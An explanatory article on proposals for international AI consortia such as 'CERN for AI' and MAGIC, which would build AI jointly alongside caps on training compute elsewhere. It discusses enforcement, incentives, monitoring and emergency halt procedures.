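# International Consortia to Build Safe AI Alongside Limits on National Development

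## What is a joint project for safe AI, and what would be restricted alongside it?

An international AI consortium is a proposed body, owned or overseen by several governments, that would itself build advanced artificial intelligence. Its supporters want the resulting systems to be safe by design or, in some versions, mathematically proven safe. Some also want a legal limit on building advanced AI anywhere else, whether in companies or national laboratories. No such consortium exists yet. The idea has circulated since about 2017, mostly as a "CERN for AI", and people often confuse it with the proposal for an "IAEA for AI".

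### What a limit on computing power would catch

Frontier AI means the most capable AI systems at a given time. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, uses the term more narrowly, for general-purpose models that were trained with more computing power than any earlier model and that may threaten national security. Advocates of restraint worry most about general AI agents, which pursue goals across many kinds of task with little human direction. Even an excellent program for predicting protein shapes is not such an agent, but a system that could plan, write, buy and adjust a firm's advertising for weeks on its own would come much closer. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all economically useful mental work, and superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly all such work.

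Developers train these systems by having a computer process a huge body of data and adjust a long list of numbers until the system's output improves. The finished numbers are the model weights, and anyone with a copy can run or alter the model. Training compute is the total arithmetic used in training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. By Belfield's figures, OpenAI's GPT-2 took about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP and the later GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵, ten thousand times as much.

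Developers often learn what a model can do only after training it, when its weights may already have been stolen. This makes it hard for regulators to limit dangerous abilities directly, as they would prefer to do. The amount of compute, however, is known before training. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) adds that compute is much easier to police than data or algorithms, which anyone can copy. Frontier training needs thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that uses a noticeable amount of power. Because the chips are physical objects, sellers can refuse to supply them and inspectors can count them. Very few firms can make them. Belfield notes that many steps in the supply chain have between one and three companies, while the dual-use goods that nuclear exporters control have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each.

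For these reasons, the usual form of restraint is a compute cap, a limit on the FLOP that anyone outside the consortium may use to train a model. By September 2024, when Belfield was writing, 10²⁶ FLOP had already become a common threshold for extra scrutiny. A company that crossed it could expect to notify the government and share its safety tests, but unlike a cap, the threshold did not prevent the company from continuing.

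The conventional ways to enforce such a limit are licensing data centres and controlling chip sales. Sastry and colleagues also describe a technical method, in which manufacturers would alter AI chips so that each could exchange data at full speed only with a fixed group of approved chips. A small cluster would work normally, but slow connections between groups would severely hamper one large enough for frontier training. The same paper calls mechanisms of this kind highly speculative, and nobody has shown that they would withstand a determined attempt to get around them.

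Compute is an imperfect proxy for danger. A cap deliberately leaves most ordinary AI alone, since specialised systems can do impressive work on far less compute than frontier models use, but it would also miss some narrow systems that are dangerous. A cap that nobody lowers also gets looser every year, because better algorithms let developers train stronger models with the same compute. According to *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), the cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years, partly because of these algorithms and partly because of cheaper chips, which do not affect a FLOP count. A limit on new training also cannot recall weights that are already public. Belfield concedes that the case for governing AI through compute would be much weaker if more compute stopped yielding better models, or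 if developers learned to spread training across many scattered sites.

### Building together and inspecting each other

Twelve European countries founded CERN, the European Organization for Nuclear Research near Geneva, by a binding treaty after the Second World War. They did so because none of them could rival American or Soviet science alone, according to Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words*. CERN runs particle accelerators that physicists from many countries share, and it has no power to stop anyone from doing physics elsewhere.

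The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sets safeguards standards for nuclear activity, inspects states' nuclear sites, and helps states use nuclear technology peacefully. It does not run a weapons programme or power stations.

A "CERN for AI" would build or research AI jointly, and an "IAEA for AI" would inspect what others build and enforce rules on them. Neither name implies a ban. The agency Belfield sketches would audit data centres and check that training runs meet common standards, and its stated purpose would be to promote frontier AI as well as to make it safe. States could have such an agency enforce a cap on training or merely a list of required tests.

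### One nickname, many projects

According to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus first publicly suggested a "CERN for AI" in 2017, at a United Nations-backed summit in Geneva. Since then, people have used the phrase for plans with little in common. The Simon Institute, a Geneva think tank, catalogued 14 proposals and three existing projects that use it. *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, reports the result second-hand, in a reply that its author drafted with the chatbot Claude. According to that reply, the phrase covers four distinct things: a publicly funded counterweight to the commercial laboratories, an international safety institute that tests models, an effort to secure Europe's competitiveness in computing, and a joint project to build frontier models.

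CLAIRE, a European network of research laboratories, has used *CERN for AI* since 2018 to mean publicly owned infrastructure for researchers. Chatham House, the London policy institute, uses the phrase in response to a gap in safety work, having found no single global institution that promotes or researches safer AI. The competitive version comes mostly from Brussels. Centre for Future Generations' *CERN for AI* attributes Europe's lag behind the United States and China mainly to scarce capital and a fragmented market, and proposes computing infrastructure on which the European Union could build its own frontier models. The think tank's later blueprint, *Building CERN for AI*, puts more weight on AI that people can trust.

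Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, uses the phrase for a more ambitious idea, a single pooled civilian project that would become the world's leading AI developer. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, he compares today's rival laboratories to people constructing separate buildings who could together construct a better and safer one. He admits that the idea lacks a detailed plan that fits the incentives of companies and states. People are still giving the phrase new meanings. After OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics, Koukoulopoulos (2026) used it in *A CERN for AI-assisted science?* to urge scientists to set up an institutional response to AI in research.

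Sastry and colleagues sort possible joint AI projects by what they would produce. The loosest version would just provide computing resources to any large AI research project. A "CERN for Frontier AI" would train frontier models, aiming to do so safely and for everyone's benefit. A "CERN for AI for Good" would apply AI to public goods such as clean energy and medical research, and a "CERN for AI Safety" would study how to understand and control AI systems.

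Whether a joint project could comply with a compute cap depends on the kind of work it does. A project that applies AI to crop yields or drug discovery could often stay under the cap, and one that does safety research might manage with existing models. A project that trains frontier models would exceed the cap, so it would need an exemption from a rule that binds everyone else. Most of the hard questions about control, security and fairness come from that exemption.

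### Four kinds of institution

Ho, Brundage and nine other researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities group the jobs an international body might do into four models. They present these as idealised types that existing organisations could take on or combine.

The most modest proposal is a Commission on Frontier AI, which would bring experts together to report on the technology's opportunities and risks, much as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for the climate. Its weakness is that it would have less evidence to work with. The climate panel's recent assessment drew on some 14,000 papers, and there was no comparable body of research on the risks of advanced AI in 2023. This would make it harder for the experts to resist pressure from the governments that appointed them.

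An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set safety standards, help countries apply them, and possibly monitor compliance. This is again the "IAEA for AI", although Ho and colleagues draw as much on the bodies that oversee civil aviation and those that combat money laundering. Monitoring could range from self-reporting to inspections of large data centres, and more intrusive monitoring is harder to agree on. States would also need a reason to join. Countries could refuse AI imports from jurisdictions without international certification, just as they refuse their airspace to flights from jurisdictions without it in aviation.

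A Frontier AI Collaborative comes closest to being a joint builder. It would acquire or develop cutting-edge AI and distribute it, especially to societies that commercial developers serve poorly. It could do this by buying access from existing companies, without ever training a frontier model. Its closest precedents include Gavi, the alliance that funds vaccines for poor countries, though the paper also cites the Atomic Development Authority, the international owner of dangerous nuclear activity that the United States proposed after 1945. The Collaborative's central difficulty is that widely sharing a useful general-purpose model may also be dangerous.

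The remaining model, an AI Safety Project, would give leading researchers the computing power, engineers and access to AI models they need for technical safety work. Ho and colleagues doubt that companies would readily open their most valuable models to outsiders, and worry that the project might draw safety specialists away from frontier labs. Of their four proposed institutions, this is the one based on CERN, so the phrase "CERN for AI" does not always refer to a project to build frontier systems.

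None of the four institutions has the power to forbid AI development. The paper mentions controlling inputs such as chips only as something the Governance Organization might do, and it rates developing frontier AI as at most a "maybe" for serving any of the goals it lists. Ho and colleagues do make a suggestion they call speculative, that states could earn access to the Collaborative's technology by joining a regime of stricter rules. A consortium with a restraint goes much further, because it combines the Collaborative's development work with the Governance Organization's enforcement and makes the rule a prohibition.

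### The possible combinations

Building jointly and restraining others are separate decisions, and states could take either without the other.

| Combination | What states would do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Joint builder with a ban | Build advanced AI together and forbid it elsewhere | MAGIC, the Multinational AGI Consortium |
| Joint builder alone | Pool resources to build, while rivals carry on | Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative |
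| Ban alone | Forbid everyone to build, with no shared exception | If Anyone Builds It |
| Neither | Rely on national rules, expert reports and voluntary standards | A scientific commission on its own |

Under MAGIC, which Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed in 2023, only the consortium could build AI above a set level. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, proposed a looser arrangement in 2024. Frontier training would move into one international facility, and countries could accumulate large amounts of compute only if they signed a verifiable commitment to safe practices. A monitoring agency would supervise the sharing of the facility's models.

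Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) advocates joint development without a ban. It addresses "bridge powers", countries that have real AI talent and resources but are too small to sustain frontier development alone. It argues that a partnership of these countries could feasibly produce frontier models, and that their sovereignty depends on it. The plan responds to a fear of dependence on others, and bridge powers can pursue it without persuading the United States or China to stop anything.

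*Why not use international cooperation to build AI safely*, a web page from If Anyone Builds It that accompanies a book arguing for a worldwide halt, opposes a joint project. It argues that nobody has the technical ability to build such AI safely, and that an international team would not change this, just as an international team of alchemists would be no better at making gold than a single alchemist. It does accept that any joint project would need a ban everywhere else, because the collaborators would otherwise not have enough time.

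Some proposals don't fit into a single row. Belfield combines an American-led project of allied states with an inspectorate and a chip agreement that would deny advanced chips to countries without certified regulation. Certified countries could still train their own frontier models, so the restriction is initially less than a ban. A later phase would merge the remaining projects into the joint one, which could leave it with a near-monopoly.

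*A CERN for AI is a distraction* says that almost nobody explicitly argues for a pause together with a merger of the leading companies, although it regards that as the version of a "CERN for AI" that would help safety. Without a pause, it expects the politically popular alternative, a new European laboratory, to stay two or three generations behind. It favors binding red lines first and an IAEA-style inspectorate afterwards, but would support a pause with joint development if anyone seriously proposed it.

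## Why might a ban need a joint builder, and a joint builder need a ban?

People who want both a joint builder and a ban think that either would fail alone. A builder that put safety first would fall behind rivals that did not, and states would eventually leave a ban that gave them nothing. Supporters hope that the ban would give the builder time, and that the builder's benefits would give states a reason to keep the ban. The claim about time is fairly solid, but the claim about benefits is weaker than it looks.

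### Safer designs lose an open race

The alignment tax is the extra cost, delay or lost capability of building an AI system safely. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, call it a "safety tax". Connecting a system to the internet and giving it more compute makes it more capable and easier to sell, so a competitive market favours developers who do both. The paper proposes a consortium that would instead work on systems with limits built in. One candidate, "cognitive emulation", would imitate human ways of thinking so that people could predict what the system cannot do. Another, the open agency model, keeps a system's picture of the world separate from its planning and acting. The paper concedes in a footnote that none of these designs can compete with black-box systems, whose inner workings nobody understands, once those systems get more compute. It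 also grants that there is little empirical evidence yet for safer architectures. These weaknesses in its preferred technology explain why the proposal includes a ban.

People sympathetic to David "davidad" Dalrymple's Open Agency Architecture make a similar concession. Under this design, developers would check an AI's plans in a formal model of the world before carrying them out. Kolly and Segerie explain it in *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, a post that Dalrymple proofread. Their first criticism is its high alignment tax, because major laboratories would have to agree to stop developing ever larger models for at least a year, and for longer if the simulation needed a great deal of computing.

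Most of that tax is delay. Dalrymple expects the world model to cost less than the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's main particle accelerator. The largest technology companies could afford that, but none of them could recover a year in which its rivals had kept going. The plan also uses AI systems close to AGI to write the world model, so the laboratories would have to stop just when they were nearest to building AGI. Kolly and Segerie warn that the plan could fail quickly if even some of the major laboratories refused.

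A ban would also keep the consortium's safety research from speeding up outside developers. Hausenloy and colleagues imagine researchers at the consortium learning to get the same capability out of smaller black-box models, which would improve safety. Without a ban, an outside developer could apply the same method to the largest models and get a much more powerful system.

A joint builder needs limits on others only if it intends to develop AI more slowly than they would. The Oxford Martin initiative's *Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, which proposes a builder that would race, does not call for a ban. It accepts that bridge powers would probably need significantly more investment to keep up with a moving frontier.

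### What a ban has to offer

Countries that accepted broad limits on AI would give up real benefits. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) considers a cap on training compute signed by China and the NATO countries, and assumes that no signatory can switch off another's chips. The great powers would then have few material reasons to comply, and the main one left would be to avoid damaging their reputations. The strength of that reason depends on the value of a good reputation, which is highest if countries with advanced AI keep gaining from trade with countries that lack it. Finke regards that as uncertain.

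The consortium is meant to give countries a reason to accept a ban. Hausenloy and colleagues would offer membership to every country, so that states with no hope of leading in AI would get a say in its direction and a share of the results. The first results would be scientific advances like AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein shapes. Such discoveries cost almost nothing to copy, so the consortium could give them to every member. General-purpose systems would follow if the narrow ones went well and the consortium judged its systems safe enough. Members would share the economic gains.

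This is a good offer to a country that is far behind, but a much poorer one to the United States, which would be giving up a lead. The benefits are therefore likely to persuade the United States least, even though a ban would not be worth much without its consent.

### An invented example

Some arithmetic shows how benefits and enforcement might work together. The numbers are invented and measure nothing.

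Suppose a state has joined the ban and is thinking of training a forbidden model in secret. If nobody finds out, it gains 100. If inspectors detect the model, the state gains nothing and incurs a penalty of 50. If the probability of detection is *d*, cheating is worth 100 × (1 − *d*) − 50 × *d* on average, or 100 − 150*d*.

When *d* is 0.6, cheating is worth 10. If honest membership brings benefits worth more than 10, a state that cares only about its average return will comply. The same state would comply without enforcement only if the benefits exceeded 100, and without benefits only if *d* exceeded two thirds. The pairing argument is most attractive here, because modest benefits could make up for imperfect inspection.

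The calculation assumes, however, that a cheating state gets none of the benefits, which would be true of a state that left openly. A state that cheated secretly would keep receiving its share until someone caught it. If the benefits are worth *B*, this adds (1 − *d*) × *B* to the gain from cheating, and a state does better by complying only when *B* is greater than (100 − 150*d*) / *d*.

| Chance of detection | Benefits must exceed, if a cheat forfeits them at once | Benefits must exceed, if a cheat keeps them until caught |
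|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | No amount is enough |
| 0.3 | 55 | 183 |
| 0.6 | 10 | 17 |
| Above two thirds | No benefits needed | No benefits needed |

The correction is small when inspection is decent but very large when it is poor, because benefits deter secret cheating only if somebody can detect it and withdraw the benefits. A joint builder can therefore supplement an inspectorate but not replace it.

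Heavier penalties could partly replace the benefits. If the penalty in the example were 200 instead of 50, a detection rate above one third would be enough to deter cheating without any benefits. In a proposal on the forum LessWrong, eva b suggests using such pressure to bring reluctant states into a ban. Members would refuse to sell AI hardware and software to outsiders or to buy AI services from them, and penalties could then escalate through sanctions and embargoes to economic isolation. But embargoes also hurt the countries that impose them, and a state that had secretly built a superintelligence might be impossible to punish.

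### Shared catastrophe and broken promises

In the example, cheating is like theft, in that the cheat gains and the others lose. Its most serious omission is that an AI beyond anyone's control would threaten the cheat too. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) includes this danger in a model of two states that must each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. In the model, racing carries a 15% chance of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers, and the harm from a catastrophe may be much greater than the value of winning.

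If the same 15% applied in the invented example, with no inspectors and no benefits, a cheating state would have an 85% chance of gaining 100 and a 15% chance of losing some amount *C*. Cheating would stop being worthwhile once *C* passed about 567. A government that thought losing control would be six times as bad as winning would be good should therefore keep the ban even if it got nothing in return. This is a real problem for the premise that a ban needs to offer something in return. But a government that put the risk at 1% would have to think losing control about a hundred times as bad as winning was good, so the strength of this objection depends heavily on what leaders believe about the risk and the stakes.

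Even in the model by Roussel and colleagues, fear of catastrophe does not always stop two states from racing. If they are nearly level and fear catastrophe less than losing, both race. If they take the danger more seriously, both may prefer a joint pause but still race because each suspects the other will. In another outcome, the leader pauses and the state behind it sees a chance to overtake.

A joint builder would help in some of these situations more than others. The state that is behind is the most likely to want a share in a common project. Two states that already want to pause but do not trust each other need assurance, which inspectors provide better than a share of the benefits would. Roussel and colleagues also find that a pause is easier to sustain when the winner's advantage is smaller. A project that promised to share its results widely might reduce that advantage, provided that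 states expected it to keep the promise.

The promised benefits might well not be enough. In the example with *d* at 0.6, benefits worth 10 were enough, but a government that saw only a one-in-four chance of receiving them would need a promise of 40. The consortium's largest benefits would also come last, after years of narrow scientific work, and only if its general systems were judged safe.

The joint builder has two duties that conflict. It is supposed to stop, perhaps for years, whenever it cannot show that the next system is safe, but it is also supposed to continue supplying the benefits that keep states committed to the ban. Narrow scientific systems could resolve this conflict by continuing to produce discoveries during a long halt. But many of these systems would not need an exemption from the cap, so states could get the benefits without the builder.

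### A ban with benefits but no exempt builder

The most detailed design for restraint alone comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence. In November 2025 four of its researchers published the full text of a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors, who would monitor them on site. Smaller runs would be unrestricted. The draft also bans further training of existing models above 10²³ FLOP, because many of their weights are already public.

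The cap is about a twentieth of GPT-4's training compute. Hausenloy and colleagues suggested the same cap in 2023, but the two proposals differ on whether anyone may exceed it.

Members would have to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia AI chip, in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen of these chips cost around $500,000 in 2025, more than nearly all hobbyists could afford. The limit is meant to fit the training thresholds. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. The treaty would also restrict research into better training methods and more efficient chips. Otherwise, on the trend the paper cites, the compute needed for a given level of ability would fall by a factor of three every year, and home computers would eventually become dangerous.

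Scher and colleagues count a joint global project among the alternatives to their plan, and call preventing superintelligence until the risks are under control "the only acceptable solution". But their draft still leaves room for joint work. The coalition's technical body could permit runs above the cap for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles or medical technology, though either the United States or China could veto this. The staged path to the treaty includes pooling resources, so that countries could benefit from AI without paying for their own programmes, and later sharing some research infrastructure. One possible condition for lifting the limits is "a globally-monitored AI development project that proceeds with due caution".

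The disagreement with MAGIC is thus largely about timing. MAGIC would start building, carefully, as soon as the ban took effect. Scher and colleagues would first wait for a mature alignment field with a record of solving problems over many years, which they say could take decades.

The paper also accepts that a ban should give its members something. Members could keep making AI chips and using them under supervision, while non-members could not buy them, which the paper describes as a positive incentive to join. If the paper is right, a ban should reward restraint, but this does not show that it needs a joint builder, because the reward need not come from a frontier laboratory.

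That reward might not be large enough. For a country that already owns the chips, permission to keep using them is more like avoiding a penalty than receiving a gift. The reward would also have to keep governments committed for decades, while they thought about the medicines and growth that stronger systems might have brought.

Others who favor restraint alone put little weight on rewards. The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* piece *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* relies on leaders coming to see how little anyone understands AI systems, and on monitoring and strict enforcement for governments that do not. In the invented example, this means a high *C* for most states and a high *d* for the rest.

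### Is an exempt laboratory any safer?

Critics of MAGIC object that a compute cap exists because nobody knows how to build safely beyond it, whoever runs the laboratory. If the cap is so low that crossing it is harmless, governments will want to cross it for urgent projects of their own. A cap high enough that crossing it might be fatal should bind the consortium too. A cap that applies to everyone is also easier to defend politically than one that exempts the consortium.

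One reply is that the exemption covers a different way of building AI. Hausenloy and colleagues would begin with models about as capable as those of 2023 and try to make them provably safe. The consortium would slowly expand them only if that worked. If it could not prove a system safe, it would stop and wait for new evidence. On this view, the critics treat exceeding the cap as the danger, when it is only a proxy for it. A system with proven limits might be safer above the cap than a black box just below it. This reply depends on how good the proof is, and if no proof ever came, the laboratory would have to stop work.

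Another reply is that having fewer laboratories reduces the danger, though how much depends on the risk at each one. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a careful laboratory has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. Five acting independently would have about a 23% chance of causing one between them, so closing four would remove most of the danger. If the chance at each were 90%, closing four would barely reduce the overall danger. Supporters of a consortium tend to picture something like the first case and supporters of a total ban something like the second, so much of their disagreement about institutions comes from different estimates of the risk at each laboratory.

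*If Anyone Builds It* also gives reasons to doubt that the consortium would stop when it should. Its director might have to refuse thousands of research proposals over several decades, while scientists promised cures for cancer and great wealth. The operators at Chernobyl had tried their safety test three times in earlier years and went ahead in 1986 partly because another failure would have been embarrassing. NASA had postponed the launch of the space shuttle Challenger three times before the flight that killed its crew.

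The two accidents were chosen because they were accidents, so they cannot show how often organisations delay a fourth time and never make the news. The page also expresses less confidence about institutions than about AI. A simpler version of its concern still holds, though. Finke expects companies with money at stake to work hard to meet whatever condition would relax the limits, regardless of the condition's purpose. Other groups might try to keep the limits in place after AI had become safe. A consortium that ruled on its own progress would have a conflict of interest, because it would be judging its own application.

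States could separate the job of building AI from the job of deciding when the builder may proceed. None of the arms-control and environmental treaties that Finke surveyed sets out criteria for ending the whole treaty, so an AI agreement would have little to copy. He recommends a fixed period of restraint, with a new organisation working from the start to define the conditions under which development could safely resume. The same organisation could decide whether a joint builder might move to its next stage, and it would have less to gain than the builder from approving the move.

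### Inspectors first

Other critics would leave the joint laboratory aside for now and begin with binding red lines and an inspectorate. They think AI safety lacks enforcement and political will more than it lacks research. They also think setting up an inspectorate would be far easier than merging rival companies, and they point out that the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have both asked for something like the IAEA.

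Supporters of agreeing on red lines first cite cases in which the rules came before the institution. The European Union passed its AI Act before all the technical thresholds were settled, and created its AI Office afterwards. The nuclear case fits less well, because states approved the IAEA's statute in 1956, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which the agency now polices, came into force only in 1970. If anything, it is a better precedent for starting inspections early than for agreeing on red lines first.

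Brundage, in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, argues that such an agency would not be enough to prevent international crises over AI. Iran had signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty and IAEA inspectors worked in the country, yet in June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed its nuclear sites. Inspectors can tell governments what a rival is doing, but they cannot change what the rival wants or stop its enemies from attacking. A stake in a common project might change what a rival wants, which is the best reason to think a ban would eventually need more than inspection.

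States would not have to create both bodies at once. MAGIC's compute cap would need inspectors from its first day, but MAGIC would build general-purpose systems last under its own plan. Governments could set up the inspectorate, share the results of narrow scientific AI under the cap, and wait to decide on an exempt builder until someone presented a safety case.

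## What would a body with the sole right to build advanced AI look like?

The most complete design for a body exempt from the limits on AI development is still MAGIC, which Hausenloy and colleagues proposed in October 2023. MAGIC would have a monopoly on advanced AI and a duty to put safety before speed. It would work in one of the most secure facilities on Earth, and member states would share the results. Later designs keep the exclusive right but change who decides how the body may use that right.

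### Why only one laboratory

Hausenloy and colleagues object to rules that require testing only after a system is built. A system may improve quickly during training, so they want overseers who watch the whole run and can abort it at any sign of dangerous abilities. They conclude that development must happen in one central facility, with a moratorium everywhere else.

That conclusion doesn't quite follow, because inspectors could sit in several companies' data centres and stop training runs there. MIRI's draft treaty proposes roughly this for runs just below its cap. The case for a single laboratory depends more on the race between developers, since inspectors in rival countries would face constant pressure to let their own companies keep up.

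In *We Can Prevent AI Disaster Like We Prevented Nuclear Catastrophe*, Miotti compares MAGIC to the way states handle deadly germs. They ban research on engineering lethal pathogens or confine it to laboratories with very high biosafety levels, while ordinary drug research continues under regulation. The comparison supports confining dangerous work and leaving most AI alone, but it does not support a monopoly, because there are dozens of high-containment laboratories, run by many countries.

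Any state could join MAGIC, although the United States and China might lead the first coalition. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* instead proposes an "Intelsat for AGI", named after the satellite organisation, which would focus on a coalition of democracies that includes the United States. Open membership makes security harder, so Hausenloy and colleagues would have many states take part in the moratorium but only a small group of scientists do the most advanced work. MAGIC would choose these scientists for expertise, check them for security risks and conflicts of interest, and try to represent many countries. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest Singapore as a site because it is stable, technically skilled and on good terms with both Washington and Beijing.

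### Two thresholds and the means to enforce them

The moratorium would use two limits on training compute. Runs at or above the lower limit, the "Frontier Threshold", would face closer monitoring, strict reporting and regular audits by the national government. Runs at or above the higher limit, the "Horizon Threshold", would be illegal by default outside MAGIC. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest 10²⁴ FLOP for the Horizon Threshold but give no number for the Frontier Threshold.

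Enforcement would begin with cloud companies, which rent computing power to almost all AI developers. Member states would order these companies to refuse any training run above the cap, and would check that other members did the same. The paper argues that this would require no new domestic monitoring, because cloud companies already track the size of training runs for business reasons.

This works less well for a developer that owns its data centres. Elon Musk's xAI, for example, built its own, so a rule for cloud companies would leave it reporting on itself unless inspectors visited.

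Over time, cheaper chips would let more people assemble enough computing power to break the ban. In 2023 the compute researcher Lennart Heim estimated that fewer than 100 actors, and probably about 30, could gather enough for a state-of-the-art model. Hausenloy and colleagues therefore propose that members keep a directory of AI chips and refuse to export the chips, their designs and the equipment for making them to any state that doesn't join or breaks the rules.

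In some versions, MAGIC would also run a "compute bank", a central pool of computing power that outsiders could use remotely while its operators monitored their work. Safety researchers outside MAGIC would work on fundamental problems, such as understanding a model's internal calculations and proving that a system stays within set bounds. The bank could soften the monopoly considerably, but the proposal leaves open whether its users would have to stay under the cap.

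### Matching, expanding and stopping

MAGIC would start by experimenting with the largest models of the day, which in 2023 meant systems like GPT-4, and try to make them easier to interpret and limit. It would then have to build a provably safe system that matched existing AI. After that, it would expand its systems slowly, or stop if it lacked proof of safety.

GPT-4 was far above the suggested cap, so if MAGIC trained a model that large, it would need its exemption at the first stage, before it had proved anything. It could avoid this by modifying an existing model, but then a company would have to hand over the model's weights.

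This start is hard to reconcile with the paper's plan to build narrow scientific systems before general-purpose AI, since GPT-4 is general-purpose. Starting with the narrow systems is the more cautious choice.

"Slowly" has no stated rate, but invented figures can illustrate it. If each step doubled the training compute and each safety case took a year, a project that started at GPT-4's level of compute in 2024 would reach 25 times that level in about 2029. Commercial developers made the same increase in less than two and a half years, so MAGIC could keep to the slower pace only if the ban held.

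### How far the frontier has passed the cap

When Hausenloy and colleagues proposed the cap, leading models were already being trained with more compute than it allowed. Such models had used more than 10²⁵ FLOP since GPT-4 appeared in March 2023, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025). Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, estimates that xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 500 times the cap. That was the largest known training run in Epoch's summary from mid-2026. Developers often keep their figures secret, so the true record may be higher.

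Epoch AI also finds that frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a factor of 500 is nearly four years of growth. Poleg's *Frontier training compute* charts continued exponential growth up to August 2026.

Larger data centres have also made forbidden runs much shorter. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculates that the largest site in December 2025 could complete over 20 runs of GPT-4's size in a month, which is enough computing for more than 400 runs at the cap of 10²⁴ FLOP. If all of the site's chips could work efficiently on a single run, it would reach the cap in under two hours. Lee expects a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to be able to complete over 225 GPT-4-sized runs a month by the end of 2027, which would cut the time to about ten minutes. Inspectors who visited every few weeks could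 easily miss runs this short, so monitoring would have to be continuous and probably automatic.

Governments that adopted MAGIC now would have to decide whether to raise its cap on training compute. Companies would more easily accept a cap near today's frontier, but it would permit training runs that the original proposal meant to forbid. Keeping the cap at 10²⁴ would outlaw a scale of training that leading companies have used for more than three years. A moratorium on new runs would also leave existing models in use, and MAGIC's first task, matching existing capability, would now mean working with systems much more powerful than GPT-4.

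### The limits that its designers concede

Hausenloy and colleagues would lower the cap over time to keep up with better algorithms. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the trend Scher and colleagues cite, the cap would have had to drop to about 4 × 10²² FLOP by October 2026 to keep the same abilities out of reach. In less than three more years, it would fall to the compute used to train GPT-2, a model from 2019. Each reduction would subject more ordinary developers to the ban. Hausenloy and colleagues accept that a compute threshold may eventually stop being workable, which makes the ban a temporary way to buy time.

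A monopoly might also slow the safety research that is supposed to justify it. Hausenloy and colleagues admit that a variety of research groups would probably make faster progress than one institution. As a fallback, they suggest a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, each with its own scientific direction. They add that much of the work can be done remotely, so scientists would not all need to move to one site.

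The network would lose some of the safety gained by closing laboratories. Nine careful laboratories, each with the invented 5% chance of catastrophe used earlier, would together have about a 37% chance if they acted independently. Common rules could reduce this, but only if the laboratories followed them and did not all overlook the same danger. The network would also give thieves more places to steal the weights from.

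Hausenloy and colleagues want MAGIC to vet its research before sharing it, even with scientists from member states, because its safer methods could strengthen unsafe models elsewhere. This is sensible, but it would leave outside safety researchers without some of the most relevant results. Miotti's rule in the *TIME* essay, that MAGIC should share breakthroughs only once it has shown them to be safe, is hard to apply here because a method may be safe in one system and dangerous in another.

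The paper sets aside political feasibility and the laws a ban would need. It describes a path in which the United States and a few other countries that oversee most advanced development would first impose national moratoria, which would then lead to a treaty. Nearly all its claims about MAGIC's safety therefore assume that others have already secured a ban.

### Giving the builder a kill switch

Miotti (2025), in *Taking control*, gives MAGIC much more power over other developers. The paper, which Miotti first wrote with Akash Wasil for the British AI Safety Summit of November 2023, keeps the cap at 10²⁴ FLOP and calls it the "moratorium threshold". MAGIC would set this threshold and update it. If the limit were too loose, someone could build AGI outside MAGIC, and if it were too strict, it would delay harmless work. (The paper has "low" and "high" the wrong way round in explaining this.)

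Miotti also proposes a "danger threshold" below the cap, again without giving a number. Companies could train models between this threshold and the cap only if they first convinced a MAGIC-certified regulator that the risk was acceptably low. Miotti is reacting to the voluntary policies that AI companies began to publish in 2023, under which they test their models for dangerous abilities as they scale them up. Miotti thinks these policies treat a system as safe until an auditor shows otherwise, whereas the nuclear industry has to show safety in advance.

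The evidence might include an explanation of how the system reaches its conclusions, or a demonstration that tricking it past its safeguards would cost more than $100,000. But Miotti says experts do not know how to show this kind of safety. If regulators applied the rule strictly, no company could pass, and the ban would in effect begin at the danger threshold. If they accepted weaker evidence to let some companies pass, the rule would be more like the voluntary policies Miotti criticises.

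MAGIC would also maintain what the paper calls a "kill switch", which is largely an emergency procedure. Officials would watch for signs of danger, raise an alarm, and order developers or computing providers to halt a training run or withdraw a model from use. Governments would practise the procedure every few months. In one suggested drill, officials would imagine that a new trick let ChatGPT users carry out highly dangerous cyberattacks, and OpenAI would take the service down for a few minutes.

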